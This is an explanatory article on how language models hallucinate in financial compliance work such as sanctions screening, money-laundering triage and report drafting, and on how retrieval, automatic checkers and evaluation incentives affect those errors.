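# Hallucination, Confabulation and Overconfidence in Language Models Used for Financial Compliance

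## What compliance work asks of a language model, and what counts as a hallucination

Financial compliance is the work that banks, brokers and payment firms do to follow regulations and keep criminal money out of the accounts they run. Most of this work consists of reading rulebooks, customer files, sanctions lists and long tables of payments, then writing down what was decided and why. Firms and researchers have begun to use large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, for parts of it because the models work fast and write well. But the models sometimes invent rules or payments, and the invented sentences look just like the accurate ones around them.

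Most people call this hallucination, and some prefer confabulation. Both words have several definitions. A bank measuring how often its system hallucinates can get very different rates from the same output, depending on which definition it uses.

### How fluent text comes out false

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. From all the text so far, the model computes a probability for each token that could come next. Software picks one, adds it to the text, and the cycle starts again. Developers set those probabilities by training: they run the model over an enormous body of text and keep adjusting it so that the tokens that really came next get higher probabilities. (Further rounds of training turn the raw predictor into something that answers questions.)

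No step in that cycle checks a fact. Training text contains many rule citations, so a model can easily reproduce their form (a chapter number, a subsection, a "must"). But the exact digits of a particular citation, and the exact condition that goes with them, may have appeared in that text once or never. The generative AI volume of the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), from the US standards agency NIST, treats false output as a natural result of this design. Predicting the next word from statistics can produce text that is accurate, wrong or self-contradictory.

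The picking step usually involves chance, and its outcome depends on a number called the random seed. The same question may therefore get different answers when the seed changes. One of the definitions below relies on this.

### Four tasks, and the expensive mistake in each

Some compliance questions are about the rules themselves, such as what a firm must do once it suspects that a transaction involves money laundering. *RIRAG* (Gokhan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduces ObliQA, a set of 27,869 such questions built from the rulebooks of Abu Dhabi Global Market, a financial free zone whose 40 regulatory documents run to 640,000 words. The obligations relevant to one question are often in several places, so *RIRAG* sets three requirements for a good answer: the source must support every sentence, no sentence may contradict the source, and the answer must cover every obligation in the relevant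 passages.

An invented obligation creates pointless work for the firm. An omitted condition is worse, since the firm may break a rule while believing that it complies. In *Automated Regulatory Compliance Question Answering in Financial Services with Domain-Adapted Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Deußer, Pillai and colleagues (2026) describe both failures and add that a model sounds equally confident in either case. They asked two small models ObliQA questions without giving them any rule text, and the models produced plausible regulatory prose that misstated obligations, left out binding conditions and cited nothing.

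In sanctions screening, every bank compares its customers with official lists of people it must not serve. *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?* (Huyut, 2026) describes the process. Software searches the lists for each customer's name and raises an alert for every near match. Almost all of these alerts are false, because many people share a name and one name can have many spellings (the Arabic Abd al-Rahman may appear in a Turkish bank's records as Abdurrahman). A first-level analyst then checks whether the customer's birth date is incompatible with every birth date listed for that person, and whether the two names are distinct or variants of one name. The analyst clears the alert if there is clear evidence that the customer is a different person, and otherwise sends it to a second-level investigator. An unnecessary referral wastes some of the investigator's time, while clearing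 a listed person is a sanctions breach.

Behaviour such as a run of cash deposits, or money leaving an account as soon as it arrives, triggers money-laundering alerts. Torres, Cheng and Hu (2026), in *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs*, define triage as deciding whether to dismiss the alert, monitor the customer or escalate to a full investigation. Their model receives the alert, the payments behind it, the customer's profile, the bank's policy and sometimes earlier cases, and returns a decision with reasons. The main danger is dismissing a real case. Gokhan and colleagues mention that the Canadian authority FINTRAC fined the Royal Bank of Canada C$7.5 million for failing to report suspicious transactions.

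Suspicious cases end in a suspicious activity report, the formal document in which a firm tells the authorities what it has found. Investigators have traditionally written these by hand, gathering transaction details and customer information into a narrative in the regulator's format. *AI Application in Anti-Money Laundering for Sustainable and Transparent Financial Systems* (2025) describes the process as slow and the results as uneven. Drafting these reports is an obvious use for a language model. *Co-Investigator AI* (Naik et al., 2025) presents a system that turns risk indicators and payment details into a draft for an investigator to review and refine. Invented transactions and wrong amounts are the serious errors here, because the report puts a named customer under suspicion. *KONTOGRAPH* (Abolfadl, 2026), a study of a real-time detection system, notes that a human investigator must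 be able to verify the grounds given in such a report.

### Counting wrong decisions

Sanctions clearing and triage both end in a decision, and three ordinary ratios describe how good the decisions are.

- Miss rate: true cases that the system wrongly clears, divided by all true cases. (Recall is the same thing from the other side, the share of true cases that the system catches.)
- False-positive rate: innocent cases that the system escalates, divided by all innocent cases.
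- Precision: true cases among the escalated ones, divided by everything the system escalates.

None of these means much alone. A system that escalates every alert has a miss rate of zero but a false-positive rate of 100%, and Huyut included such a system as a baseline. Huyut also tested three openly available language models on synthetic customers and real sanctions lists. The models escalated between 0.4% and 12.5% of the innocent customers who had triggered an alert. They also cleared 1.6% to 2.2% of the listed persons, excluding a small group of customers whose birth dates a data error had corrupted.

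Huyut's miss rate covers only listed persons who triggered an alert. The basic name search raised no alert for 6.9% of listed persons, so no analyst, human or machine, would have had the chance to catch them.

False-positive rate and precision also have different denominators, so similar figures can describe opposite situations. In Huyut's test, a simple rule that checked dates of birth had a false-positive rate of 18%, meaning it correctly cleared 82% of the innocent customers with alerts. The threshold rules that Torres and colleagues used as their baseline for triage had a precision of 0.18, meaning 82 of every 100 escalated alerts were false. The rules also missed 22% of the suspicious alerts.

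Precision also depends on how rare true cases are. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 alerts concern people who are on the list, and that a system has a miss rate of 2% and a false-positive rate of 5%. It escalates 98 listed people and 4,995 unlisted customers, and wrongly clears two listed people. Its precision is just under 2%. Most test sets contain a far higher share of true cases than a bank's daily queue does, so a precision figure from a test set will usually overstate the system's precision in practice.

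### Giving the model a source

For tasks that end in text, a lot depends on whether the model is given source text to work from. In closed-book answering, it has only what it learned in training. Retrieval grounding, also called retrieval-augmented generation or RAG, adds a search step. Someone first divides the rulebook into passages; Deußer and colleagues used 13,705 from the Abu Dhabi documents. For each question, a search program ranks the passages by shared words, similarity of meaning or both, and gives the model the question and the best few passages (ten at most in their system). The model then writes its answer from those passages, and a reader can trace the answer back to a provision. The search is the weak point, because clauses in different chapters often use nearly the same wording but differ in scope or exemptions, so the program can easily fetch a clause that looks right but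 applies to somebody else.

A supplied source also gives an answer a second thing to agree with, apart from the facts, and this is where the definitions begin.

### Two distinctions

In the broad sense, a hallucination is content that a model presents as fact but that is false or unsupported by the source it was given. The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) gives a similar definition and describes the two standard ways of classifying hallucinations.

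One is the distinction between faithfulness and factuality. An answer is faithful if it agrees with the supplied source, and factual if it agrees with the world. The two can come apart. If the bank's document store still holds last year's version of a rule, a model can copy the old threshold perfectly and produce an answer that is faithful and false. (The broad definition counts this as a hallucination, though the person to talk to is whoever maintains the document store.)

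The other distinction is how an answer departs from its source. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, while an extrinsic one adds something that cannot be checked against the source because the source does not cover it. Alansari and Luqman use the question of who wrote *Pride and Prejudice* as an example. The answer "Charles Dickens" is an intrinsic hallucination because it contradicts the reference text. An answer is extrinsic if it names the correct author but adds that she completed the manuscript in 1797, which the reference text does not mention. They note that such an addition may well be true.

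Papers differ on the second distinction. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) defines an extrinsic hallucination as one that is inconsistent with the training data or with reality, so a true addition doesn't count. Its intrinsic category can also include cases where a model leaves out crucial details of a document, whereas Alansari and Luqman's definition covers only what the model generates. The treatment of omissions matters a lot for compliance. If an answer presents a conditional duty as unconditional, that sentence is wrong and counts as a hallucination under any definition. If the answer leaves out a second duty altogether, every sentence may still be correct. Gokhan and colleagues' coverage requirement penalizes that omission, but an answer with the same omission passes a check that looks only for false or unsupported sentences.

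### The dispute over "confabulation"

The word "confabulation" comes from psychiatry. Patients with dementia or Korsakoff's syndrome, a severe memory disorder, sometimes fill gaps in their memory with invented events, without meaning to deceive anyone. Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, argue that "confabulation" describes a language model's errors better than "hallucination" does. A hallucination in the medical sense is a sensory experience with no outside cause, and a language model has no sensory experiences. They concede that "confabulation" is less widely understood and less evocative.

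NIST adopted the term "confabulation" and gave it a very wide meaning. It covers false content that a system presents confidently, output that diverges from the prompt or other input, and output that contradicts what the system generated earlier in the same exchange. This is roughly the broad definition of hallucination plus self-contradiction. NIST notes that some commenters object to "hallucination" and "fabrication" because these words attribute human characteristics to software. The same objection seems to apply to "confabulation", since it is the name of a symptom of brain damage.

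*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) uses a much narrower category, confabulation, which it defines as an answer that is both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that it changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed. In the paper's example, a model asked about the molecular target of the drug sotorasib sometimes gives the correct protein variant and sometimes a different one, even with identical instructions. The definition excludes answers that are wrong every time because the training data were wrong, false output that a model gives in pursuit of a reward, and systematic failures of reasoning. The paper considers it unhelpful to group these errors with confabulations because they have different causes, although they look alike to a user.

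Some psychiatrists reach a partly similar view through the clinical analogy. De Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues (2026) argue in *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?* that a model that repeats an error from its training data is misinformed and has not confabulated. A recent technical paper, *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, likewise uses "confabulation" for answers that are arbitrary or that conflict across repeated attempts.

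Suppose a regulator lowered a reporting threshold last year, but a model gives the old figure every time because most of its training text predates the change. This is a confabulation under NIST's definition but not under that of Farquhar and colleagues, because the error is not arbitrary. Their detection method involves asking the same question repeatedly and measuring how far the answers differ in meaning. It would not flag ten matching answers that all gave the old threshold, which is why they warn that it does not help when a model's output is systematically wrong. Their narrower definition is better for building a detector because it covers errors that one test can find. But it is far too narrow for a bank that wants to know how much false text reaches its files, since the regulator will not care whether an error was arbitrary.

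### One draft, four faults

An invented case shows how the categories work. A customer who owns a flower shop makes five cash deposits within two weeks: €4,800, €4,900, €4,700, €4,850 and €4,950, or €24,200 in all. Two days after the last deposit, €23,500 goes to a company abroad. The file holds these payments and one page of the bank's policy, section 4, which requires investigators to consider whether deposits just below €5,000 are an attempt to stay under a reporting threshold. Investigators decide how to rate the risk. A language model drafts a report from this file, and four of the report's sentences need a closer look.

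| Sentence in the draft | What the file and the world show | Faithful to the file? | True? | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Cash deposits came to €29,200." | The deposits add up to €24,200 | No | No | Intrinsic hallucination |
| "Section 9.3 of the policy requires the bank to close the account." | The file holds only section 4; the full policy ends at section 7 | No | No | Extrinsic hallucination |
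| "The receiving company was founded in March." | The file gives no founding date; the public company register confirms March | No | Yes | Extrinsic hallucination, although true |
| "The risk of money laundering is low." | The facts point the other way, and an experienced investigator would rate the risk high | Does not apply | Does not apply | Error of judgement, no hallucination |

The third sentence is a problem even though its date is correct. An investigator who has only the file cannot tell it apart from the second, and the process that happened to produce a correct date this time can produce a wrong one next time.

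The fourth is probably the worst, because a low rating may mean that nobody ever files the report. The sentence weighs the facts badly but doesn't add or misreport any, so it is still not a hallucination. It would be one if section 4 fixed the rating, for instance by classing every such pattern of deposits as high risk, because "low" would then contradict the source. As long as the policy leaves the rating to judgement, the file contains nothing to check it against, and a program that looks for unsupported facts will pass it.

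Similarly, in Huyut's test, one model, qwen3.8-flash-next, cleared 24 listed persons. In 17 of those cases, its own output did not class the name as different or the date of birth as conflicting, so the written policy required the alert to go to the second level. Huyut remarks that a reviewer who read only the reasons would find a correct analysis with a wrong decision attached.

The flower-shop draft contains three hallucinations under the broad definition, two if only falsehoods count, and also two under Cossio's wording. Under Farquhar and colleagues' definition of confabulation, the number can't be determined from a single draft. It would require running the model again to see whether the total is €29,200 each time or varies.

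The same thing happens with real measurements. Torres and colleagues used several measures to score one set of model outputs on synthetic money-laundering alerts. For the model working without retrieved evidence, the rate of numerical inconsistencies (amounts, totals, thresholds or sequences that disagree with the evidence) was 11%. The rate of policy hallucinations (claims that the cited policy does not contain) was 14%. But 38% of the evidence items that the model cited did not exist, and for 46% of the sentences in its reasoning, the cited evidence did not contain the names or figures in the sentence. These percentages have different bases, so they should not be added together. A vendor could cite the 11% and a critic the 46% for the same system on the same alerts.

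## The view that source evidence and automatic checks make the problem manageable

Those figures are for a language model working alone, and few people propose running a compliance department that way. In the same experiment, Torres and colleagues tested a version that had evidence to cite and extra checks on its work, and all four error rates fell by at least 70%. People who build compliance software tend to conclude from results like this that reliability depends on the whole system, so a bank can get dependable records from an undependable model if it adds sources and checks.

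### The argument and who makes it

The argument starts from the fact that a bank already holds most of the evidence its records refer to. Amounts and dates are in the payments table, the customer's details are in the file, and the policy is in a document with numbered sections. An ordinary program can compare a draft with all of these. If they don't match, the model rewrites the passage or a person takes over. The model may invent things as often as before, but how many of them reach the file depends on how many the checks miss.

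The case for layering checks depends heavily on whether their misses are unrelated. Suppose a model puts an error in 14 of every 100 drafts, and a check catches 90% of the errors. About 1.4 drafts per 100 then go out with an error. A second check with the same catch rate reduces this to 0.14 if its misses are unrelated to those of the first. If both checks miss the same errors, the figure stays at 1.4.

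The usual automatic check is a second language model that grades the first one's output, known as LLM-as-judge. The judge is least reliable on confident, plausible fabrications, and it tends to be wrong in the same cases as the model it grades. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026) therefore adds checks that do not use a language model. A program looks for each extracted value in the source document and tests whether the lines of an invoice add up to its total.

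Pesaranghader and Li (2026), researchers at the Canadian bank CIBC, take a similar view in *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models*. They recommend matching each remedy to the cause of the error. If a model quotes an old lending rate because its training data are out of date, the bank should supply the current rate from a database, because retraining the model would be a slow and poor fix.

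*4 Ways we've engineered around the AI hallucination problem* (Datta, 2026) presents the boldest version of this view, and it comes from a company with a commercial interest in it. Datta is chief product officer of Unit21, which sells banks and fintech firms software for handling fraud and money-laundering alerts. The post says hallucination was a frightening problem in 2023 but that production systems have since "engineered around" it. Unit21 runs each of its AI agents on past alerts with known outcomes and adjusts it until accuracy reaches 95% or more. For facts about transactions, the model writes a database query and the database returns the exact values, so the model doesn't have to read them from a long table. Each call to a model includes only the data for one narrow task. Unit21 also sets the temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is, to zero or close to it.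 A judge model then monitors the output, and analysts handle the uncertain or important cases.

Much of this is sensible engineering, and Datta is candid about some of its limits. A temperature of zero doesn't stop a model from being wrong; it makes the model more likely to be wrong in the same way each time. (In Farquhar and colleagues' terms, it turns confabulations into consistent errors, which a good test set can still catch.)

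The 95% accuracy figure is harder to assess because the post doesn't give a miss rate or the size of any test set. Almost all alerts are false, so a program that cleared every alert unread could exceed 95% accuracy on an ordinary queue while missing every true case. The "correct" answers also come from past decisions by analysts on Unit21's platform. The company uses only its better-scoring analysts, but an agent that repeats a mistake they all make will still be scored as correct. Unit21's agents process over 213,000 alerts a month. If 5% of those were handled wrongly, the judge model and the analysts would have more than 10,000 errors a month to catch. Datta writes that the complete system makes fewer errors than the manual process and that Unit21 can prove it with data. That may well be true, but the post, which closes by inviting readers to book a demonstration, doesn't include that data.

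### One alert, step by step

Torres and colleagues describe their triage system in enough detail to follow a single alert through it, such as one about the flower-shop owner discussed earlier, with five cash deposits just under €5,000 and a transfer abroad.

1. **Gathering evidence.** Every item that the system can retrieve has a permanent identifier, a date and a label that controls who may see it. A filter keeps the items that fit the customer, the period and the type of alert. A search program then ranks them by relevance, with a quota for each kind of evidence so that payments can't crowd out policy. For the flower shop, the bundle might contain T1 (the deposits), T2 (the transfer), K1 (the customer profile) and P4 (section 4 of the policy).

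2. **Writing the record.** The model fills in a fixed form with a decision, a confidence level, reasons and suggested next steps. Every paragraph of the reasons must cite at least one identifier, and the model may cite only items in the bundle. It must also list contradicting or missing evidence separately from the evidence that supports its decision.

3. **Checking and rewriting.** An automatic checker confirms that each cited identifier exists in the bundle. It also compares amounts, dates, the order of events and any thresholds with the evidence. If the draft gives the deposits as €29,200, the checker returns a specific complaint (the total conflicts with T1) and the model tries again.

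4. **Changing the evidence.** A correct citation can still be decoration. The model may have settled on "escalate" for some other reason and then attached the policy passage that sounded best. So the system runs counterfactual checks, which alter the case and run the model again. Some of them remove an item that the reasons lean on. With T1 gone, the model should stop citing the deposits, and its reasons or its decision should change accordingly. Others edit a fact, for example by making each deposit €2,000.

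In step 4, the model itself proposes edits within a size limit, and plausibility rules reject impossible ones, such as negative amounts. A separate rules engine or scoring model must also show that each edit changes the risk. The edits that pass go into the record, where an investigator can see which facts would change the answer.

The table gives the main results. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2PR/(P + R), and is high only when both are high.

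| System | Citations that exist | Numerical inconsistencies | Invented policy | Precision | Recall | F1 for escalation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold rules | n/a | n/a | n/a | 0.18 | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| Machine learning on the payment network | n/a | n/a | n/a | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| Language model alone | 0.62 | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| Language model with retrieval | 0.96 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.49 | 0.73 | 0.59 |
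| Full system, with counterfactual checks | 0.98 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.53 | 0.75 | 0.62 |

Most of the improvement comes from retrieval. The language model alone makes worse decisions than the network model, which writes no text, but with retrieval it does slightly better. The counterfactual checks add a little more. Their clearest effect is on the removal test, in which Torres and colleagues took away a critical item of evidence. The full system adjusted properly 76% of the time, compared with 57% for retrieval only, so in about a quarter of cases its stated reasons still didn't change as they should have when evidence they supposedly relied on was removed.

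The full system is more precise than the threshold rules but has slightly lower recall. For every 100 suspicious alerts in the test, the rules escalate about 433 alerts and catch 78 of the suspicious ones, while the full system escalates about 142 and catches 75. Investigators would have about a third as much to read, but the bank would miss 25 suspicious cases instead of 22. Since missing a case is the more serious mistake in triage, a bank would want to lower the system's escalation threshold and check how much of the reduction in reading remained.

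### How much weight the triage results can bear

The language model alone got only the alert summary and some of the transactions. Torres and colleagues still scored it on whether its citations existed in an evidence bundle it never received, and on whether its statements about policy matched a policy collection it couldn't see. The jump from 0.62 to 0.96 therefore mostly reflects having something to cite. The rise in F1 is more meaningful because it concerns the decisions, although it too compares a model that had the relevant information with one that didn't.

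Another problem is that the checker enforces much of what the metrics measure. It rejects drafts with non-existent citations or wrong amounts, and the evaluation then counts those same errors. A good score therefore shows that the checker works, but is little evidence about errors it doesn't cover. *FinVerBench* (2026), a benchmark for checking financial statements, acknowledges this about its own rule-based checker, which has perfect recall "by construction" for errors that break one of its rules.

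The share of sentences whose names and figures appear in the cited evidence is a somewhat more independent measure. It rose from 0.54 to 0.83 with retrieval and to 0.88 in the full system. But a sentence can contain the right names and figures and still draw the wrong conclusion. Torres and colleagues call the measure an imperfect proxy and would like experts to review the reasons. The checker would also miss the fault Huyut found in the sanctions test, where a correct analysis was paired with the wrong decision.

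The paper also says that the checker ran on all the language-model systems, which would include the model alone. If so, it is hard to see how 38% of that model's citations could still point to nothing, unless the system stopped after a few rewrites. The paper attributes part of the full system's advantage over plain retrieval to the rewriting loop, though by its own description both had the loop. No version used retrieval without the checker, so the results can't show how much the checker contributes.

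The main dataset, SynthAML10, contains 20,000 alerts and more than 16 million transactions, sampled from a statistical model of confidential records at the Danish bank Spar Nord. The AMLSim simulator supplied further cases by planting known laundering patterns in artificial payments. Torres and colleagues compiled the policy collection themselves, as short notes on the usual warning signs. The planted patterns probably match these notes better than a real customer's behaviour matches a real bank's policy. The paper does not name the two language models, and its table gives a single figure for each condition with no margin of error, so nobody can repeat the test exactly or work out how a current model would perform.

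The study is decent evidence that retrieval improves both the decision and the audit trail on artificial cases. It doesn't give banks an error rate they can use for planning, and doesn't claim to. It recommends running such a system in the background on a bank's historical alerts before using it on live ones.

### Drafting the suspicious activity report

A report to the authorities is longer than a triage note, so invented details are harder to spot. *Co-Investigator AI* describes an initial approach that gave raw case data directly to models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3. The models handled simple cases well, but in cases with several subjects, overlapping crimes and long payment histories, they invented interactions and transactions even when explicitly told to add nothing. Investigators spent as much time checking and correcting the drafts as they had saved by not writing them.

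The developers responded by splitting the work among agents, programs that each do one narrow job, often using a language model. Software first turns the raw data into structured summaries and masks personal details before any outside model receives the data. A classifier estimates which crimes are likely. Specialist agents then examine factors such as payment volume, country risk and unusual locations, and another agent writes the narrative from their findings.

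A validation agent compares the finished draft with the original data, including amounts, date ranges, jurisdictions and identities. It uses fixed rules for some of these checks and a language model to grade coherence. Discrepancies go to the investigator, who edits the draft. The developers deliberately avoided a process in which someone just presses "approve".

The design deals with the right failure, but the evidence that it works is thin. Six investigators from a fintech company rated the drafts on a scale from 1 to 5. Completeness averaged 3.52 and time savings 3.06. The developers divided these ratings by five, and from this *Co-Investigator AI* concludes that drafts are 70% complete and save around 61% of investigators' time. The paper reports no timings. A rating of 3.06 is roughly the midpoint of the scale, and by the same conversion the lowest possible rating would have counted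 as a 20% saving. The paper also does not count invented transactions before and after the validation agent runs, though these were the reason for building the agent.

*Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) comes closer to measuring the problem. It concerns money mules, people who pass criminal money through their own accounts. Evaluators who didn't know which model had written an explanation scored it for factual accuracy, including whether the figures matched the case and whether any were invented. They had only 20 confirmed alerts. Even a perfect result on so few would leave the true error rate uncertain, since a system that errs in 14% of cases has about a one in twenty chance of making no errors in 20.

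### Checking one claim at a time

The checks so far mostly compare citations, amounts and dates. *FinGround* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) checks every statement in an answer, using a method that depends on the kind of statement. Its system answers questions about company filings, a task closely related to compliance work.

After the usual search and a first answer, the system splits the answer into atomic claims, which are statements small enough to be true or false on their own. For example, "Revenue rose 8% to $42.3 billion in the third quarter" contains a growth rate, an amount and a period, any of which could be wrong while the others are right. The system then sorts the claims into six types.

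| Type of claim | Example of an error | Check | Share of test claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical | Revenue of $42.3 billion, actually $38.7 billion | Match against the table cell | 31.2% |
| Temporal | A decline in the third quarter, actually the second | Compare periods | 18.7% |
| Comparative | Growth of 15%, actually 8% | Recalculate | 16.8% |
| Entity | Chief operating officer described as finance chief | Match names and roles | 14.3% |
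| Computational | Gross margin of 62.4%, actually 58.1% | Find the formula, fetch the inputs, recalculate | 13.8% |
| Regulatory | A reference to a rule that doesn't exist | Look up the rule | 5.2% |

The type of claim matters because a computed figure, such as a gross margin, may appear nowhere in the filing, so a checker that looks for a matching passage can't tell whether it is correct. FinGround picks a formula from a library of 47, takes revenue and costs from the filing's tables and calculates the margin, allowing half a percent for rounding. On 200 computational claims, FActScore, a general-purpose checker, caught 57% of the errors and FinGround caught all of them.

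The system then labels each claim as supported, contradicted or unverifiable. If a claim is contradicted or unverifiable, the system searches again, rewrites that part of the answer and cites the exact paragraph or table cell.

Guo and colleagues also ran a control that the triage study lacks, in which they gave the model GPT-4o FinGround's search results. On FinQA, a set of questions about company earnings reports, 18.6% of GPT-4o's claims were contradicted or unverifiable without those results, and 11.3% with them. The full FinGround system's rate was 3.6%, so checking and rewriting reduced the rate by a further 68%.

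FinGround's checks removed two-thirds of the unsupported claims but didn't make the answers more accurate. Given the same search results, GPT-4o answered 75.8% of the questions correctly and FinGround 75.1%. The hallucination rate counts the same two verdicts that trigger a rewrite, so rewriting lowers it directly. But removing an unsupported claim doesn't supply the correct one, and a wrong answer can consist entirely of supported claims about the wrong item. When the system deleted the claims it had flagged instead of rewriting them, the hallucination rate stayed at 3.6% but accuracy fell to 70.2%.

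For a suspicious activity report, removing unsupported allegations is valuable in itself. Somebody who asks what a rule requires needs the correct answer.

Some of the system's weak spots also fall where compliance is most sensitive:

- On 50 claims whose false value lay within 5% of the true one, it caught 71.4% of the errors. The flower shop's deposits matter precisely because they lie 1% to 6% below a threshold. Guo and colleagues advise that a person should verify every number when small errors have material consequences.
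- Rewriting introduced a new error in 4.1% of the rewritten claims. Where an answer needed three or more rewrites, 14.3% of answers picked up at least one, though that estimate rests on about 30 answers.
- Regulatory claims were about 250 of the 4,847 in the test. Looking up a rule can expose an invented number, but it can't show that the rule applies to this firm. Deußer and colleagues' tests of retrieval on rulebook questions bear more directly on that.

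Twenty-four analysts at one financial firm also tried the system for four weeks, on 1,847 queries. They liked explanations that set the source's figure beside the answer's, and citations to a single table cell let them verify a number in seconds. They reported 27 hallucinations that the system had missed. More than half involved calculations, which the system missed because the search had not found passages containing the necessary inputs. It had a perfect score on calculations in the 200-claim test. The trial had no control group, and the 27 exclude any errors that the analysts also missed. The main tests used a version of GPT-4o from May 2024, so the starting rates are weak evidence about models in use at the end of 2026.

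### Real numbers in the wrong place

Tests on newer models suggest that invented figures are now the smaller part of the problem. *NumTrace* (Zhu, White and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on 540 questions about US company filings. The models rarely miscopied a number but often attached a real one to the wrong thing. When asked how many shares the investment group Point72 held in a games company, GPT-6 Astra answered 256. The filing lists that number as the holding of one firm in the group, while the whole group held 2,854,645 shares.

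Errors of this kind and correct sums on the wrong inputs together made up 67.5% to 81.8% of each model's failing claims. Poor search explains some of them, since the models often lacked some of the relevant passages. But a checker that only looks for the number in the source will pass the 256. Unit21's database queries have the same weakness, because a query for the wrong account returns a real balance.

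Stricter citation checks catch more bad citations but also reject valid evidence. Xu, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Same-Number Citation Swaps*, examined 192 calculations by the small model GPT-4.1-mini and found 27 that reached the right answer while citing the wrong place. A check that required an exact match between each quotation and its cited location caught all 27, but it also rejected 33 calculations with valid evidence. They then moved some citations to a different cell containing the same number, for instance from a stock index value of 191 under 2010 to 191 under 2011. Any rule that checks only whether the numbers match will accept that swap. Jev, a model that estimates whether evidence supports a claim, accepted four of the six clearly wrong swaps. Six is a very small sample, but the test isolates the fault well.

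A better remedy is to check what each number refers to. This is possible with US company filings because companies attach a machine-readable tag to each reported figure that identifies the item, the period and the unit. *VeriFin* (Hall, Shome and Eiers, 2026) describes a checker that takes its values from those tags and its formula from the question, the filing or a standard definition, never from the answer under test. A logic solver then determines whether the answer is consistent with them. If the checker can't establish the inputs or the formula, it abstains. It accepted no answer known to be wrong in any of 18 combinations of model and question set. On 600 questions answered by Qwen3-30B, a judge model accepted 166 correct answers and 87 wrong ones, while the checker accepted 304 correct answers and no wrong ones.

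Automatic checks work much less well on analyses than on single figures. *FinVerify* (Guan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) builds on the same approach with separate checks for the period, the source, comparability, the arithmetic and the definition of the measure. On questions with tagged figures behind them, 99.8% of the answers it accepted were correct. On 357 longer analyses by AI agents, 190 of which were wrong, 76.7% of the answers it accepted were correct, compared with 56.4% for a judge model that had less evidence.

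The 76.7% comes from the 90 analyses the checker accepted, of which 69 were correct and 21 were wrong. It rejected 65 other correct analyses and abstained on 33 more, so it failed to accept more than half of the correct ones. The test also favored the checker, because Guan and colleagues had derived their error categories from the same 190 wrong analyses.

A compliance file contains both kinds of material. Payments resemble tagged figures because each has an account, an amount, a currency and a date, and a strict checker could verify a draft against them almost perfectly. The payments table has no field for whether a run of deposits is suspicious or whether an exemption covers a particular customer. A bank could therefore get every amount in a report right and still have no automatic check on whether it should have filed the report.

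## The view that training and scoring reward confident guessing

Automatic checks are meant to catch errors after a model makes them. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), a group based mainly at OpenAI, examine why the errors arise. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, they argue that training on text makes some false statements statistically unavoidable, and that the tests developers use to compare models then reward a confident guess over "I don't know". If they are right, better grading could prevent some of these errors. A revised version in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), adds an experiment.

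"Why Language Models Hallucinate" opens with an example in which the model DeepSeek-V3 was asked for Adam Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

### Why true training text still leads to false output

The mathematical part of the argument links writing true statements to a simpler job, sorting statements into valid and invalid ones. Kalai and colleagues imagine a sorting test in which half the items are valid statements and half are random plausible errors. Any language model can take the test, because it assigns a probability to every statement. The rule is to call a statement valid if its probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible errors. They prove that

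error rate when writing ≥ 2 × error rate when sorting − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements above the cut-off and their share of the text it is meant to imitate.

Suppose a woman's birthday is on record somewhere, but not in the model's training text. The model has learned that a date belongs in the sentence but not which one, so it gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. There are 364 wrong dates, so the cut-off is 1/364 and every date falls below it. The sorting rule therefore rejects the right date along with the wrong ones. The right date makes up half the test, so the sorting error is 50%. There are two valid responses (the date and "I don't know") and δ is zero, so the bound is 1 − 2/364, or 99.5%. The model's true error rate is 364/365,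 or 99.7%.

A model that output "I don't know" about her would make no error. But the text it is trained to imitate gives a date, so δ would be 1 and the bound would fall below zero. Training pushes δ towards zero, since a model with a large δ could improve its predictions by rescaling its probabilities. Training a model to imitate text well therefore also makes it produce a date. This applies to base models, which have only been trained to predict text. Kalai and colleagues stress that later training can break this link, and that hallucination is inevitable only for base models.

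A developer could estimate the bound for facts that follow no pattern. The hallucination rate should be at least roughly the share of these facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing's method for estimating what a sample has missed. The number of facts seen once indicates how many the model has never seen, just as a birdwatcher whose list is full of species seen only once has probably missed many others.

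The bound also subtracts (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples. This term is about 12 percentage points for a million examples and half a point for a billion. The proof assumes that the training text contains no errors, and Kalai and colleagues expect models trained on real text to make more mistakes.

### Rule numbers, thresholds and dates of birth

A private customer's date of birth is a clear example of a fact that follows no pattern, and no model should state it from memory. In sanctions screening, the customer file and the list normally supply the dates and the model only has to compare them, so the bound is barely relevant there.

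Some thresholds appear in the training text more often than others. A national reporting threshold that every training manual repeats is like a country's capital, which models rarely get wrong. A bank's internal limit, or an exemption for one kind of firm in one free zone, may appear once or never. The outdated threshold discussed earlier is a different problem, because the old figure may appear thousands of times. *Innovation* (2026) points out that the earlier mathematical framework, which produced the once-seen result, defines a fact as any statement that the source documents could contain. By that definition, the old figure still counts as a fact.

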